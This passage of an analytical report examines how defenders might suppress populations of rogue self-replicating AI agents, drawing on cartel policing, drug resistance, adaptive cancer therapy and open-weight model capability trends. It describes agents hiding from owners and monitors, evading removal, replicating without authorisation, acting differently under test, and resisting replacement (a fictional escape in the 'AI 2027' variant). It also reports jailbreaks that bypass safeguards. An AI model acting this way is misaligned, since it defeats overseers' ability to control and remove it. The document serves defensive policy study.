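Other things changed in those years, so the rise alone doesn't show that the strategy caused the killings. Calderón, Robles and colleagues (2015), in *The Beheading of Criminal Organizations and the Dynamics of Violence in Mexico*, compared places where the authorities had removed a leader with similar places where they had not. Removing a leader increased killings between cartels, mostly in the first six months, and increased homicides among the general population for longer. Removing lieutenants seemed to increase violence only in places on transport routes.

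Calderón and colleagues suggest two reasons: rival cartels attack the weakened group to take its territory, and its own local cells start robbing and extorting people once nobody restrains them. Other researchers reran the analysis with the original data and code and reproduced 13 of the 15 results they checked.

Lindo and Padilla-Romo independently studied the same strategy in *Kingpin Approaches to Fighting Crime and Community Violence*. The effects they found fell mainly on working-age men, the people most likely to be involved in the drug trade, while domestic violence and infant mortality did not change. A general breakdown in local conditions is therefore a less likely explanation for the killings. Phillips (2015) found in *How Does Leadership Decapitation Affect Violence?* that violence fell in the short term only after arrests of mid-level leaders, then increased in the longer term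 as groups split and new ones formed.

These results may not apply to rogue agents, which have no drug market to fight over. If the agents depended on a coordinator to share discoveries, removing it could push the population below its critical size. If they could work alone, removing the coordinator might split a group that defenders could watch into many that are too hard to monitor.

### Recruitment and arrests

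A cartel can lose members constantly and still grow. Rafael Prieto-Curiel, Gian Maria Campedelli and Alejandro Hope (2023) tried to explain how in *Reducing Cartel Recruitment Is the Only Way to Lower Violence in Mexico*. In their model, a cartel gains members through recruitment and loses them to arrest, killings by rivals and saturation, in which people leave as the organisation gets too large.

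Nobody has a list of cartel members, so they fitted the model to a decade of data on homicides, missing people and imprisonment. They estimated that the cartels had 160,000 to 185,000 members in 2022 and had to recruit 350 to 370 people a week to avoid collapse. They then projected what different policies would do by 2027:

| Policy | Change in weekly deaths, 2022–2027 | Change in cartel membership, 2022–2027 |
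|---|---|---|
| No change | +40% | +26% |
| Twice as many arrests | +8% | +6% |
| Half as much recruitment | −25% | −11% |

In this projection, doubling arrests does much better than changing nothing, but only cutting recruitment makes the cartels smaller. Part of the difference is that doubling arrests would remove about 110 more members a week, while halving recruitment would keep out about 180. The model doesn't show how a government could halve recruitment or what that would cost.

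El Salvador shows that arrests can work if they are made on a large enough scale. Since March 2022 its government has imprisoned more than 80,000 people, over 1% of the population, and the official homicide count fell from 1,147 in 2021 to 114 in 2024. However, homicides were already falling before the arrests began, and the authorities have had to release thousands of people they wrongly detained. The equivalent for rogue AI would be shutting down huge numbers of machines suspected of running it, and accepting that many were not.

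Cutting recruitment of rogue agents would mean patching vulnerable machines and stopping new releases. In the simple growth model, additions and losses matter equally, so defenders should choose whichever they can change more easily. Patching has the advantage of working against agents nobody has found.

### Whether rogue agents could be deterred

Focused deterrence works on people who understand the threat, believe it and have something to lose. It is unclear whether a rogue agent would meet these conditions. An agent pursuing a task might not care about being deleted, or might expect another copy to finish the work. Boston's police threatened whole gangs because members could restrain one another, but copies of an agent that never communicate cannot restrain one another.

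The larger obstacle is the defenders' own policy. If they delete every rogue agent they find, an agent gains nothing by staying harmless, except that defenders may take longer to find it. In the inequality above, p₁ exceeds p₀ only because harmful behaviour attracts attention, so the policy would mainly reward concealment. To offer a bargain, defenders would have to leave some known agents running, check that they were not copying themselves, and find a way to tell agents about the offer. The Swarmchasers volunteers did exchange messages with agents, but those agents had little reason to hide.

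Defenders might have an advantage that Israel lacked in judging an adversary's intentions. If they captured an agent, they could run copies of it in thousands of invented situations, which no spy agency can do with an enemy commander. But an agent's aims can depend on its instructions and stored memory, so two agents with the same weights may pursue different goals. An agent may also behave better when it recognises a test. Early accounts of the July 2026 incident and METR's later investigation differed on the agents' motives, and anyone investigating an agent on a stranger's machine would probably have less complete records.

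**Slow growth.** Mowing the grass requires an opponent that recovers slowly. If a sweep removes a share f of a population and leaves its growth rate unchanged, the population is back to its old size after

recovery time = doubling time × log₂(1 / (1 − f))

Going by the 2016 memo, Hamas's forces were growing fast enough to double in about five and a half years. The next table compares that with the five-day doubling time used earlier for agents on household devices.

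| Share removed | Recovery if doubling takes 5.5 years | Recovery if doubling takes 5 days |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.8 years | 2.6 days |
| 50% | 5.5 years | 5 days |
| 90% | 18 years | 17 days |
| 99% | 37 years | 33 days |

A government can organise a campaign every few years, but agents that grew this fast would require a sweep every month, even if each sweep removed 99% of them. Suppression would therefore have to be continuous and largely automatic. Agents that doubled only once a year would allow much more time between sweeps.

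**Reliable intelligence.** Israel had intercepted communications and a copy of the battle plan, and it was watching a territory about 40 kilometres long. Defenders against rogue AI would be searching for hidden agents anywhere on the internet, with no reliable way to count them, so they would have even less reason than Israel to treat a quiet period as safe.

Deterrence should work better on the people who might release rogue agents, since they can go to prison. Governments could follow Boston's example by reserving their harshest penalties for releasing an agent that copies itself, while treating an accidental escape leniently if the person responsible reports it at once. Leniency would give people a reason to report escapes while there were still only a few copies to find. Harsh penalties would do less to deter anyone who thought investigators could not trace the agent to them.

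## How suppression selects for agents that are harder to remove

A sweep removes most of the agents that are easiest to find, so the survivors are probably better, on average, at withstanding the methods the defenders used. If their copies have the same advantage, the next sweep will remove a smaller fraction of the population.

Biologists call this selection, and it is how bacteria become resistant to antibiotics. A drug kills the susceptible bacteria in a patient, but those with a protective mutation survive and multiply. According to *Coexist or eliminate?*, resistance often then spreads to other species. The Global Research on Antimicrobial Resistance Project estimated that resistant bacteria directly caused 1.27 million deaths in 2019.

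### An example with two types of agent

Suppose a rogue population has 1,000 agents, of which 990 are easy to remove and have a reproduction number of 0.5. The other ten have a reproduction number of 1.2 and are harder to remove, perhaps because they are instructed to stay idle while a machine's owner is using it.

| Generation | Easy to remove | Hard to remove | Total | Share that is hard to remove |
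|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 990 | 10 | 1,000 | 1% |
| 2 | 248 | 14 | 262 | 5% |
| 4 | 62 | 21 | 83 | 25% |
| 6 | 15 | 30 | 45 | 66% |
| 7 | 8 | 36 | 44 | 82% |
| 10 | 1 | 62 | 63 | 98% |
| 20 | 0 | 383 | 383 | 100% |
| 26 | 0 | 1,145 | 1,145 | 100% |

The total number of agents falls by 96% over the first seven generations, so the campaign seems to be working. The total then rises, and by generation 26 it exceeds its starting level. The ratio of hard-to-remove agents to easy-to-remove ones grows by a factor of 1.2 / 0.5, or 2.4, in every generation, so the hard-to-remove type goes from 1% of the population at the start to a majority by the sixth generation.

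The population recovers only because the hard type's R is above 1. If it were 0.9, hard agents would still become the majority, but the population would eventually die out. Defenders therefore need to know R for the agents that are hardest to remove. The average across the whole population starts at about 0.51, which would wrongly suggest that the population will die out. Even with an R of 1.2, hard agents could die out by chance. In the model used earlier for small populations, this happens 16% of the time starting from ten hard agents and 83% of the time starting from one.

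Agents that are hard to remove are probably also harder to detect. If defenders can detect 20% of the easy agents and 2% of the hard ones, they will find about 198 agents at the start and 23 in generation 26, a fall of 88%, even though the population has grown.

Farmers may have caused something similar with African swine fever, a viral disease of pigs. In parts of Asia where the virus is now established, many farmers now remove only the pigs that look ill, often without laboratory tests, instead of slaughtering whole herds. According to *African swine fever control in the context of endemic persistence*, this may favour strains that cause mild or unusual illness, because pigs carrying them stay in the herd and keep infecting others. Removing rogue agents only when they cause noticeable trouble would favour quiet agents in the same way.

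### The dispute over evolvable AI

In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels applied this reasoning in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) to "evolvable AI", meaning AI systems that can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution. The abstract, reprinted in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, describes two scenarios. In the "breeder" scenario, people control which systems reproduce, as farmers do with cattle. In the "ecosystem" scenario, systems reproduce in the open without human control, and those that leave the most copies become common. A rogue population would fit the ecosystem scenario.

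Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue that any attempt to control such a population "(unless 100% efficient) will select for the capability to circumvent the control". They therefore want people to keep complete, centralised control over AI reproduction, according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's press release *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*. They also consider breeding AI riskier than breeding animals, because farmers have bred animals for traits such as milk yield, which do not help a cow escape, while developers select AI for intelligence, which might. An AI would not need superhuman intelligence to be dangerous, since even the rabies virus can manipulate the mammals it infects.

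The philosopher Maarten Boudry objected in an essay and then in a shorter PNAS commentary. *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* argues that people have bred every AI system so far, and mostly for obedience. Users and criminals may select for other traits, but Boudry compares them to dog breeders, whose varied tastes produced many kinds of dog. Chess programs have become far better than any human player without becoming harder to control. Even the Darwin Gödel Machine, an experimental system that produces modified versions of its own code, keeps them largely according to their scores on coding tests that people chose.

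These arguments are about AI under human control, but Boudry concedes in the essay that someone will plausibly release self-replicating AI outside that control eventually, by accident or on purpose. Defenders would probably find it very hard to eliminate completely, the essay says, because their efforts would select for AI that evades them. In *The Selfish Machine*, an earlier paper with Simon Friederich, Boudry had already accepted that superintelligent AI reproducing without supervision could be a grave danger.

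But Boudry expects an arms race that neither side wins permanently. Defenders have updated their tools against computer viruses for decades, and no virus has been truly catastrophic. Obedient AI systems would help defenders hunt stray ones. Stray AI could threaten human survival only if it improved too quickly for anyone to respond, which Boudry considers very implausible, since parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction.

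Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, argued that when the collapse of human society is a possible outcome, governments should act on the worst case that experts think possible. They added that breeding can go wrong because developers can judge a complex system only by its behaviour, and tests may miss rare but catastrophic failures. They also cited the self-replication experiments by Pan's team and Palisade as evidence that AI could soon begin to evolve without human control. The reply does not discuss computer viruses or AI hunters, the two parts of Boudry's case most relevant to whether people could live with some surviving rogue AI.

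The exchange has narrowed the disagreement to how soon such evolution could happen and how much damage it would do. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry argues that excessive caution can also do harm, as with opposition to nuclear power, but he endorses a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) point out that regulators would need a way to measure when a system had become able to evolve.

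### What rogue agents could pass on

Selection works only if agents differ in ways that affect their survival and their copies inherit those differences. But computers copy files almost without error, so a million agents could run on identical weights. If they also had the same instructions and tools, those that survived a sweep would have survived by luck, and their copies would be no harder to remove.

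However, an agent that survives by luck can sometimes pass its advantage on to its copies. An agent running on a private network that defenders cannot inspect will probably copy itself to other machines on the same network. Those copies are just as safe from removal, even though the model itself has not changed.

Agents can also change many things besides their weights. Cadotte describes a coding agent whose copies inherit its instructions and working notes and can revise them. If the agent recorded that defenders had caught every copy that used a particular server, its descendants could avoid that server. Each countermeasure might favour its own kind of evasion. Cadotte warns, for example, that restricting resources can favour agents that get them in other ways.

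Bacteria have to wait for a useful mutation, but an agent could look for a solution and pass it on immediately. It could also find useful code elsewhere and add it to its own, which Stuff compares with bacteria acquiring genes from one another. Agents that shared a message board could spread a solution to agents not descended from them. The Toronto worm adapted in a simple way, without selection, by reading newly published advisories.

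How quickly a suppressed population becomes harder to remove depends on how often such changes occur. Suppose one new copy in 10,000 is of the hard type, with an R of 1.2. If no agents arrive from outside, N easy agents produce on average

further copies before dying out = N × R / (1 − R)

If R is 0.5, a population of 1,000 agents produces 1,000 copies, and the chance that at least one is hard to remove is about 10%. If R is 0.9, the population produces 9,000 copies, and the chance rises to about 59%. Removing agents faster gives them fewer opportunities to adapt.

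If new agents keep arriving, there will always be more chances for a hard-to-remove agent to appear. In the earlier example of a population that settles at 50 agents with an R of 0.8, the agents make 40 copies per generation, and a hard-to-remove agent appears about every 250 generations. That is roughly every four years if the population would double every five days without removals. Only about one in six of these agents would establish a lasting lineage, so a new lasting lineage would start about every 24 years. But if agents redesigned themselves so effectively that one copy in 100 was hard to remove, a lasting lineage would start about every three months. Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth, and the answer could change with each new model.

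Doctors slow resistance by combining drugs. If one bacterium in a million resists each of two drugs, and the mutations are independent, only one in a trillion resists both. Defenders can combine methods too, but this works less well against an agent that can plan, because it can prepare for every method it knows about. Keeping the methods secret would help, and so would using several at once, before any agent could learn from the losses of others.

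The ability to plan also weakens Boudry's comparison with computer viruses. Viruses that mutate their own code mainly change how they look to antivirus software. People still have to invent new ways for them to attack, which is why Conficker stopped adapting once its creators abandoned it. Boudry is probably right that defenders' AI would help, and defenders can afford more computing power than agents on stolen machines. But their AI would need permission to enter private computers, whereas a rogue agent can break in.

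A parasite that kills its host too quickly may not have time to spread, so selection sometimes favours milder strains. Selection could similarly favour rogue agents that use little processing power and leave their host machine working well, because the owner would be less likely to notice them. But these agents could still harm people elsewhere, for example by emptying their bank accounts.

### A safety limit that expires

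Selection can also undermine a safety guarantee even when no individual agent changes. Cadotte gives an example in which two kinds of agent sometimes make unauthorised copies. Careful agents do so on 1% of opportunities and leaky agents on 51%. An evaluator certifies the population provided the average rate stays at or below 11%. At first 10% of the agents are leaky, so the average is 6%. But leaky agents leave twice as many descendants as careful ones, so their share grows and the average eventually exceeds 11%.

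| Generation | Share of agents that are leaky | Average rate of unauthorised copying |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 6.0% |
| 1 | 18.2% | 10.1% |
| 2 | 30.8% | 16.4% |

By the second generation the population has broken the limit, although every agent behaves exactly as it did when the evaluator tested it. The number of generations until the average reaches the limit is

ln(odds of leaky agents at the limit / odds at the start) / ln(relative number of descendants)

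The average reaches 11% when a fifth of the agents are leaky, which means the odds of an agent being leaky have risen from 1:9 to 1:4. When leaky agents leave twice as many descendants as careful ones, the formula gives 1.17 generations for this change. If they left only 10% more, it would give about 8.5.

Cadotte also compares the total number of unauthorised copies over eight generations, with ten opportunities in each. The expected total is 4.8 if both kinds of agent reproduce equally, but about 22.3 if leaky agents leave twice as many descendants. A limit on the average therefore needs an expiry date or repeated testing, but a limit that every type of agent had to meet would hold however the mix changed.

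This is a mathematical example. To show that a real population was evolving this way, researchers would need evidence that inherited differences affected which agents left descendants. Nobody has published such evidence for rogue agents.

### The medical case for restraint

If aggressive suppression selects for resistance, gentler suppression might delay it. Some cancer researchers have adopted this strategy because drugs often destroy most of a tumour but leave a few resistant cells. Before treatment, drug-sensitive cells use much of the space, oxygen and nutrients that resistant cells need. Killing all the sensitive cells frees those resources, so the resistant cells can grow faster, an effect biologists call competitive release.

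Hansen, Woods and Read (2017), in *How to Use a Chemotherapeutic Agent*, worked out when it is better to hold back. They compared aggressive treatment, which removes all sensitive cells as fast as possible, with containment, which keeps as many as the patient can tolerate. Sensitive cells slow the resistant ones by competing with them, but they also produce new resistant cells by mutation. If resistance has no other cost to the cell, these effects balance when the number of resistant cells is

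balance threshold = ε × (1 − δP) / δ

P is the largest total population the patient can tolerate, ε is the chance that a new cell from the sensitive population is resistant, and δ is the fraction by which each cell reduces the others' replication rate.

If there are already more resistant cells than the threshold, containment delays treatment failure longer than aggressive treatment does. If there are fewer, containment may bring failure sooner, and if P itself is below the threshold, aggressive treatment always delays failure longer. Containment works best when the patient can tolerate a large population of cells. In the model, if P is 80% of the level at which resistant cells would stop growing by themselves, containment can delay failure more than 2.5 times as long as aggressive treatment.

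*Antibiotics can be used to contain drug-resistant bacteria* reports laboratory experiments, without patients, in which sensitive bacteria held back resistant ones. The best-known human evidence comes from a small trial in men with advanced prostate cancer. In *Evolution-based mathematical models significantly prolong response to abiraterone*, Zhang, Cunningham and colleagues (2022) gave 17 men the drug abiraterone until their level of PSA, a blood marker of the cancer, had fallen by more than half. They then stopped the drug until PSA returned to its starting level and repeated the cycle, an approach known as adaptive therapy.

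| Outcome | Adaptive therapy (17 men) | Continuous treatment (16 men) |
|---|---|---|
| Median time until the cancer progressed | 33.5 months | 14.3 months |
| Median survival | 58.5 months | 31.3 months |

The men on adaptive therapy spent an average of 46% of the time off the drug, and four still had no progression after 53 to 70 months. The differences between the groups are large, but the men in the comparison group had chosen continuous treatment, so the groups may have differed in other ways. *Response to Mistry*, the researchers' reply to a critic, acknowledges that the comparison was not randomised.

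A much larger randomised trial of on-and-off hormone therapy, SWOG 9346, found no such benefit. *The Optimal Management of Patients with Prostate Cancer with Oligometastatic Disease* reports that among its 1,535 men, median survival was 5.1 years with intermittent treatment and 5.8 years with continuous treatment, a difference that was not statistically significant. Zhang and colleagues argue that earlier intermittent therapy failed because months of continuous treatment had killed nearly all the sensitive cells before the cycling began. Their explanation is plausible but rests on computer simulations.

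ANZadapt, a randomised trial of adaptive therapy, had a planned enrolment of 168 men, according to *Comparing treatment strategies for advanced prostate cancer*. ANZUP, the Australian and New Zealand group coordinating the trial, lists it as in follow-up, and no results have been reported yet.

Restraint can also backfire. In *Density dependence and evolvability limit adaptive therapy in non-small cell lung cancer*, Pressley, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) found that mice with lung tumours survived an average of 127 days on adaptive therapy, compared with 221 days on continuous treatment and 52 days untreated. They had expected adaptive therapy to help. Each group had only about five mice, but the researchers found a likely reason for the result. Untreated tumours showed little sign of growing more slowly as they got larger, so the cells were probably not competing much, and leaving sensitive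 cells alive did little to restrain the resistant ones.

### Whether rogue agents would compete

Containment could help against rogue agents only if they competed for the same scarce resource. Suppose there are a million vulnerable machines and each agent occupies one, so each agent slows the growth of the others by one part in a million (δ). Leaving 100 easy-to-remove agents running would then slow the hard-to-remove ones by only 0.01%. If one new copy in 1,000 becomes hard to remove, the balance threshold, at which competition from the easy agents offsets the new hard ones they produce, is about 1,000 agents. Defenders would tolerate only 100, so aggressive removal would always work better.

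The result would be different if every agent needed one of 1,000 poorly defended servers with powerful processors. Leaving 600 easy-to-remove agents in place would slow the hard-to-remove ones by 60%, and the threshold would be less than one agent. But those 600 capable agents, running on powerful hardware, could do a great deal of harm.

Defenders can also patch each machine they clear, which reduces competitive release without leaving any agents running. Doctors cannot easily take away the space and oxygen that a dead cancer cell leaves behind. If agents help one another, as OpenAI's did in July 2026, leaving the easily removed ones running could even make those that are harder to remove spread faster.

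Another form of restraint is to block the damage and put less effort into killing whatever causes it. *Coexist or eliminate?* discusses antibodies that disable bacterial toxins or stop bacteria from attaching to the gut. Bacteria can survive without overcoming these antibodies, so resistance may develop more slowly than it does with antibiotics, though bacteria can evade antibodies too. Freezing a rogue agent's bank accounts or hardening important systems would work in a similar way. An agent would gain less by hiding from these measures than by hiding from a campaign to delete it, but it could still look for other targets and copy itself.

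Hansen and Read (2020) point out in *Cancer therapy* that choosing containment usually means giving up the chance of a cure. A patient may accept that in return for extra years of life, but defenders facing agents that barely compete with each other would give up the chance of eradication and gain almost no time.

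## Whether a suppressed population stays weak as available models improve

Rogue agents may be able to improve without waiting for selection. An agent with its own machine can download a newer open-weight model, replace its old model with it and pass on its notes and instructions. If every agent in a suppressed population did this, the population would become more dangerous without growing.

METR, the independent evaluator, measures a model's ability by its time horizon. This is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that time horizons on mostly software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. Over a year, that is growth by a factor of

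2^(12/3.6) ≈ 10

Suppose defenders hold a rogue population at 1,000 agents, each with a time horizon of 27 hours, the longest that public models reached on METR's new tasks. If the agents always had the best public model and the trend continued, a year later each could handle tasks of about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks. If danger were proportional to the number of agents multiplied by their time horizon, defenders would have to cut the population to 100 after one year, 10 after two and one after three to keep the danger constant, which would make suppression almost as demanding as eradication.

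### The lag of open-weight models

Rogue agents would usually not have the best public models, because most of those are closed. Crawley and Tanaka note that agents could use access keys stolen from customers to run on a closed model, but the developer could cancel a stolen key once it noticed the theft. Otherwise the agents would have to steal the model's weights or wait for open-weight models to catch up.

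Open-weight models catch up with closed ones fairly quickly. The research group Epoch AI found that in the first five months of 2026 the best open-weight models were on average four months behind closed ones on its index of general ability. The lag seems to be longer for hacking. According to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, GLM-5.3, the leading open-weight model on Epoch AI's hacking index, scores where closed models did six or seven months earlier.

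The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives a similar estimate of four to seven months, based on older models. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as a closed model released four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it got only as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier.

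Agents limited to hardware such as television boxes and smart ovens would lag further behind the frontier than agents running on a consumer graphics card, because those devices have much less memory. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a finding from August 2025 that models small enough to run on such a card match the frontier within a year.

The next table applies these lags to the 27-hour figure, on the assumption that time horizons lag by the same number of months.

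| Model the agents run | Lag | Time horizon now | Time horizon in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best public model | None | 27 hours | 272 hours |
| Best open-weight model, general ability | 4 months | 12 hours | 126 hours |
| Best open-weight model, hacking | 6.5 months | 8 hours | 78 hours |
| Best model for a consumer graphics card | 12 months | 2.7 hours | 27 hours |

A constant lag behind the best models makes the agents weaker at any given time, but their ability still grows tenfold a year. Agents running on consumer graphics cards would match today's best public models in 12 months.

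The lag could also change, though the evidence doesn't show a clear trend. Epoch AI estimated the general lag at about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026. AISI found that the hacking lag had narrowed from the six to ten months it measured through most of 2025.

### Time horizon as a measure of danger

An agent that can handle tasks ten times as long is not necessarily ten times as dangerous. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that moving from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for an AI than moving from 30-minute to five-hour tasks. Above 30 minutes, each tenfold increase in task length is a roughly equal step in difficulty, so the growth in the table would be real progress. But nobody has measured how much harm an agent with a given time horizon could do.

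The harm might rise in jumps as models improve, because a partly completed break-in often gains the attacker nothing. AISI estimates that its simulated company attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. Based on time horizon alone, an agent with an 8-hour horizon would usually fail at this attack, and one with a 78-hour horizon would usually succeed.

The growth rate is fairly reliable, at least on METR's tasks. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026, on LessWrong) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error of 10% would put growth between 8-fold and 13-fold a year. The time horizons themselves were less certain, and could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

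A more serious objection is that benchmark tasks are tidier than real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared time horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. If rogue agents' work is equally messy, the estimate of tenfold growth a year is too high.

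Some of the work rogue agents do probably resembles a benchmark. An agent that tries to break into a machine can tell at once whether it succeeded, and developers can train models on tasks that a computer can check. Hiding for months provides less feedback, because an agent may get no warning before defenders remove it. Models also still do badly at some tasks that need judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Rogue agents might therefore improve faster at spreading than at staying hidden.

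### The 2024 dispute over a persistent remnant

In 2024, AI safety researchers debated what would happen if defenders could not remove a rogue AI population. One expected the population to become steadily more dangerous. Early agents might be clumsy enough for people to stop, but competition would favour agents that were more capable and better at preserving themselves, eventually pushing the population towards taking over from humans.

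The main reply was that rogue agents would live on the fringes of society and constantly have to dodge efforts to shut them down. To remain a serious threat, they would also have to improve themselves as fast as the leading laboratories, with far less computing power. Spending large sums would attract the police. This argument was not meant to cover superintelligent agents. According to the same reply, at roughly human level, the millions of AI systems that companies deploy on purpose, some for very sensitive work, are a bigger worry.

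The weakest part of the reply is its assumption that the agents must improve themselves. They don't have to train anything if they can adopt each new open-weight model. The lags measured in 2026 suggest that agents with good hardware could stay within about half a year of the public frontier this way. They would fall behind only if developers stopped publishing stronger weights, or if new models became too large for the machines the agents could get.

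An agent that switches models also risks handing its task to a model that refuses to continue, but that risk is currently small. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic, found that simple techniques bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time in simulated tests. Anthropic competes with the model's developer, Z.ai, but AISI also found that safeguards barely hindered its tests of earlier open-weight models.

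The reply is stronger on whether the agents could catch up with the laboratories, whose best models are unreleased. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports METR's estimate that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI doing AI research. Outsiders will find the estimate hard to check because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

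When progress speeds up, the same lag in months means a larger gap in ability. With time horizons doubling every 3.6 months, a lag of 6.5 months gives the best closed models a time horizon 3.5 times as long as that of open models. If the doubling time fell to 1.8 months and the lag stayed the same, the closed models' time horizon would be about 12 times as long.

A population that kept the same hardware would also have a shrinking share of the world's computing power. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the AI computing capacity added each quarter is growing about 2.5-fold a year. Mowshowitz quotes forecaster Peter Wildeford's rough estimate that AI companies already run their models with around 10,000 times as much computing power as ordinary users.

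The surviving rogue AIs could therefore become far more capable than they used to be and still fall further behind the laboratories' models. This widening gap makes a takeover by the surviving AIs alone less likely, provided the laboratories' models are under control and defenders can use them. It does much less to protect a hospital with old computers, because an agent could rob the hospital without being able to outwit a leading laboratory.

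### Early rogue agents in fiction

Writers of fictional AI scenarios have usually given weak rogue agents a minor role. In the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, the fictional company OpenBrain builds a dangerous model named Agent-4. A later writer planned an alternative version in which Agent-4 learns that the company intends to replace it with a safer model and escapes in October 2027. In this version, weaker agents have been copying themselves across the internet since mid-2026, but they are too stupid to change the main events before Agent-4 escapes.

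To plan the story, the writer compared four earlier ones. In two, an AI escapes unnoticed and defeats humanity within months. In a third, the escaped AI is its developer's most sophisticated, and it soon makes demands of the US president. Only the fourth begins with weak agents, which infect computers much as an early worm did. Governments respond by taking control of computing and telecommunications, and the agents are one of many causes of upheaval. The writer thought early trouble might leave the world better prepared, but doubted that preparation would help much against a superintelligence.

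Invented plots show that their writers assumed the main threat would come from the escape of a much stronger model, but the plots are not evidence about what will happen. None of them centres on weak agents that survive for years by adopting each new release, although that case may be more important for a policy of suppression.

### The falling critical population size

When agents cooperate, better models can also make a previously safe number of agents unsafe. In Crawley and Tanaka's model, more capable agents need fewer partners to replace their losses, so the critical population size falls.

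In the earlier worked example, a group of 16 agents succeeded 10% of the time, growth required 20%, and the critical size was 463. Suppose a new model raises the success rate of 16 agents to 15%, and nothing else changes. The critical size becomes

16 × (0.85 / 0.80)^(1/0.035) ≈ 90

If defenders had been holding the population at 300, its reproduction number would have been 0.94 before the upgrade, and it would have been shrinking slowly. After the upgrade, the reproduction number would be 1.16, and the population would start growing.

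| Success rate of 16 agents | Critical size if defenders change nothing | Share of agents lost per interval needed to keep the critical size at 463 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 463 | 20% |
| 12% | 244 | 22% |
| 15% | 90 | 24% |
| 18% | 32 | 27% |
| 20% | 16 | 29% |

An increase from 10% to 15% is small compared with the fivefold rise between two successive Claude models in Palisade's copying tests.

Better teamwork also lowers the critical size. Crawley and Tanaka note that developers are now training some models to delegate work to other agents. If this doubled the collaboration gain in the example from 0.035 to 0.07, the critical size would fall to 86, even if 16 agents still succeeded only 10% of the time.

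Crawley and Tanaka therefore want laboratories to re-estimate the critical size for every new generation of models and to gradually increase the number of agents they deploy. Defenders would have to do something similar for each new open-weight model, preferably before rogue agents adopted it. There is very little data for doing this. OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematical problem, but its published results on hacking-related tasks only cover groups of up to 16 agents.

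For agents that work alone, upgrades directly raise the reproduction number. If that number is 0.8, a 25% improvement in the agents' success rate brings it to 1.

### Improvements in defence

All these calculations hold the defences fixed, but defenders will be using better models too. The last column of the table shows how much the defences would have to improve to cancel out each upgrade. To offset a rise in the agents' success rate from 10% to 15%, defenders would have to increase the agents' losses from 20% to about 24% per interval. They could also make machines harder to break into, which would lower the agents' success rate.

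The lag of open-weight models gives defenders some time. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build complete, sophisticated attacks on software by itself, and gave access to selected defenders first. These defenders used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. Their head start lasted only until August, when GLM-5.3 came out, which can also build complete attacks by itself and which anyone can download.

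Finding a vulnerability doesn't protect anyone until the fix reaches their computer, and publishing the fix before then can help attackers. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) tested this with the Firefox browser, whose developer, Mozilla, publishes some fixes before it sends them to users. GLM-5.3 used these fixes to identify the underlying flaws and build working attacks on six Firefox releases, for about $1,000 each. Loading a web page was enough to let the attacker read a user's files and steal their saved passwords.

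This result is worrying because defenders rely heavily on automatic updates. But it came from a controlled experiment, and software companies could respond by delivering fixes sooner after publishing them.

Attacks are also getting cheaper. AISI estimates that one long run of its simulated network attack costs about $85 with the closed models Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, $46 with the open-weight model GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which is also open-weight but doesn't get as far in the attack. An agent that had to pay for its own computing could make many more attempts for the same money with a cheaper model.

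People disagree about whether attackers or defenders gain more from models that everyone can download. Hugging Face used one to help defend itself during the July break-in, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Henry Papadatos, who works on AI risk, calls this overstated. Papadatos says that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, but a hospital cannot.

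Both could be right about different machines. A cloud company can put a better detection system on all its servers at once, so agents there might become easier to suppress even as their models improve. Some routers and television boxes no longer receive updates, so agents that can run on them, or use them to get into better hardware, would become harder to suppress with every new model until the owners replaced the devices.

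## Why suppressed threats return when control lapses

Suppression works only while defenders keep it up, and success can make that harder. Once a threat becomes rare, few people see any harm from it, so spending to control it starts to look unnecessary. Governments cut budgets, experienced staff leave, and more people or machines gradually become vulnerable. When the threat comes back, it may spread faster than anyone can rebuild the control programme.

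Suppression usually leaves the causes of spread in place, so R rises again when the work stops.

### Malaria resurgences

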